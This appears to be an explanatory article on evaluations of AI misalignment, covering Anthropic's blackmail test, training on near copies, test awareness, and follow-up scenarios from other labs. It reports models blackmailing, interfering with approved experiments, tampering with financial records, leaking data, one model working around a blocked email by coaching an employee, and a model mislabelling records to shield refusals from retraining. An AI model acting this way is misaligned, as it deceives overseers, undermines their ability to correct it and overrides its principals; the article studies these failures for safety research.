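Near copies also match the test better than they match real use, because people use Claude for many kinds of tasks and few resemble a story about blackmail. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on near copies did not improve results on this kind of assessment.

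Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same problem. Anthropic trained it on near copies of the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison between the experimental models is better evidence.

Training on near copies of the test cases also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then only weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. The tagged horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had the same weakness.

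### Perfect scores on one evaluation

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that it never blackmailed anyone in the test. Of its released models, Anthropic trained only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of the test, so Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a broader improvement. The scores of later models are stronger evidence because those models did not have that training.

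Later models may have learned about the test from their pre-training data, though. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for most of their experiments partly because both had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the scenario.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing the internal signs of this recognition in Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate on the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Changing a network's internal activity can have side effects, so the loss of recognition may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a score of zero as proof that the behaviour is gone.

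Anthropic studied its own models, with its own training data and largely its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, that other companies might get different results, and that other laboratories need to replicate the work. Lynch and colleagues include researchers from outside Anthropic, but they tested finished models and did not repeat the training experiments.

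### Other simulated settings

Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers in new simulated situations to look for failures. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. In another, the founder of a failing company asks for help that would hide a suspicious payment to himself. In a third, an agent at an AI company finds evidence that the company has overstated a model's safety. The table shows how many times out of 20 runs each of some of these models misbehaved.

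| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfered with the experiment secretly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Interfered without permission but told the team | 8 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Tampered with financial records | 2 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Leaked confidential information | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These results show that Claude models with perfect scores on the blackmail evaluation can still take serious actions without permission, but they don't reliably rank the models. The researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, which could make those models look worse than others. The samples are also small, so a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still do so about 16% of the time.

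The counts can also miss harmful behaviour. In an earlier run of the third scenario, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors after the company's leaders told it to drop the matter. When the system blocked the email, Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a public question that would expose the problem. The researchers could not reliably count this kind of coaching automatically, so the last row of the table excludes it.

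In the clearest experiment, Lynch and colleagues showed other models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would support mass surveillance, and asked whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but in some prompts the researchers wrote that developers would use records with this label to train future models not to refuse.

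With that warning, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt instead said that developers would train against behaviour labelled "compliant", the model was wrong 3.3% of the time. The records and correct answers were the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that the stated consequence changed the labels. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave wrong labels 1–14% of the time with the original warning, but the researchers had chosen the kind of refusals that Claude models tend to defend.

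A stricter definition of "compliant" reduced the Claude models' errors to 7–23%. In another test, the researchers kept the original definition but let the models decline to label a record. Most Claude models then declined in most cases, but some still gave wrong labels. Opus 4.8 did so 16.7% of the time.

In many of these cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that Sonnet 4.6 had refused and that a truthful label would do harm. Training a model to reason about ethics may therefore reduce blackmail without making the model consistently honest when honesty conflicts with an outcome it favours. Neither study tested whether such training makes mislabelling more or less likely.

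Developers increasingly use models to choose and label training examples. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, used one to filter their near copies of the test. If a labelling model gives false answers to protect certain behaviour, its errors will be concentrated in the examples that show that behaviour, and a developer who checks a random sample of labels could easily miss them.
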